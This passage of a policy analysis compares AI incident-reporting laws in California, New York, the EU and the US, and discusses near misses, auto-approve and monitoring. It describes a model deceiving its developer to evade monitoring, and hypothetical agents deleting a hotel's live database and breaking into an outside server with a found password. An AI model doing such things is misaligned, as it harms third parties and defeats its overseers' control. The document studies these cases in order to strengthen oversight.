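| US critical infrastructure rule (not yet in force) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred | CISA |

The last rule implements a 2022 law. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026 and that its final provisions are unknown. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

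The triggers matter more than the deadlines. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
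3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the fourth kind requires no harm. New York's amended act closely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline, so developers must report almost the same incidents, but sooner.

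The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

### Two hypothetical incidents

In the first case, a software company's coding agent, running on auto-approve, deletes the live booking database of one of the company's customers, a hotel chain. In the second, a developer is testing a new model. The agent gets stuck, uses a password it found online to enter an unrelated company's server, and reads employees' files.

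| Rule | Deleted hotel database | Break-in at an outside company |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies' guidance | An incident if the deletion broke an explicit or implicit limit, though the software company isn't in the main audience | A clear incident, with notice to the victim |
| California and New York | Almost certainly not reportable | Probably not reportable, unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the laws describe |
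| EU, general-purpose models | Reportable only if the loss counts as serious harm to property | Possibly reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the act exempts most testing of unreleased models |
| EU, high-risk systems | Not reportable, unless the agent was part of a high-risk system | Not reportable, for the same reason |
| US critical infrastructure rule | Reportable only if the final rule covers the hotel chain | Reportable by the victim, if the rule covers it |

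Ordinary users most need to hear about failures like the deleted database, but the AI laws largely don't cover them. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, may apply instead. Under it, the accidental loss of personal data can be a breach that a company must report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. The report would include how many guests lost their records, but it would not have to mention that the agent had been on auto-approve for months.

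The model's provider may never hear of the deletion either. The software company could treat it as an embarrassing mistake and restore a backup, and then nobody would connect it with similar deletions at other companies.

Under the reporting rules in the three AI laws, a report of the break-in would go to public authorities, and the developer would not have to tell the company whose server the agent entered. Practice 8 of the US guidance recommends telling the company, but it is voluntary. A legislature could make Practice 8 binding without adopting the other nine practices.

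The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers or confirms an incident, so they would not have prevented most of the Medicare delay. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Even under a law with a 72-hour deadline, the median time between an agent's action and its disclosure could therefore still be 70 days. Requiring every report to state when the agent first acted and when the developer noticed would at least expose slow detection.

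Voluntary guidance can gain some force over time. National Law Review expects the ten practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that ignored the practices and then harmed an outsider might have trouble defending itself in court.

### Near misses and signs of excessive trust

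None of the binding rules requires developers to report near misses in general. California's fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developers, comes closest because such a model may not have harmed anyone yet. That category would not cover an agent that tried to delete a hotel's database but failed because it lacked the password.

The rules cover signs of excessive trust even less. No law in the table requires anyone to report how many sessions ran on auto-approve, how many actions passed between the last human input and the harm, or how often users approved planted commands. California requires large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but these summaries would rarely cover a programmer who no longer reads permission prompts.

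The US agencies' request for reports of near misses is a sensible start, but developers have reasons to withhold them. A candid account could become evidence against the company in court, and lawyers at National Law Review advise companies to consider having counsel direct their investigations to keep them privileged. That protects the company but can make the findings harder to share.

Keeping the reports separate from enforcement would help. In US aviation, pilots and others send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly distinguishes the continuous exchange of knowledge for learning and prevention from formal notification to a government authority. Near misses are better suited to knowledge exchange, and severe failures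 to formal notification.

The number of reports would be a problem too. If a developer ran a million sessions a day and blocked a dangerous action in one of every thousand, a rule requiring a report on each would mean 1,000 reports a day. Most would be similar, and few people would read them. The developer could instead publish monthly totals by type of action, and describe in full only the cases where the harm would have been irreversible and only the last safeguard or luck prevented it.

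Like counts of public incidents, those totals would mean little without the number of sessions and the share of dangerous actions that the developer's monitors detect. The developer can estimate that share by planting known cases and checking how many the monitors catch. Without these figures, the rule would reward companies for monitoring less, because they would find fewer incidents to report.

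Each detailed report could also record whether the user, an automatic check, a missing permission, an outsider or chance stopped the action. If users stopped 30% of near misses one year and 10% the next, their supervision may be weakening. But an automatic check might now be blocking dangerous actions before users see them, so the developer should calculate the share only from actions that reached a user. A fall in that share would give regulators and users evidence of misplaced trust before anyone lost a database.
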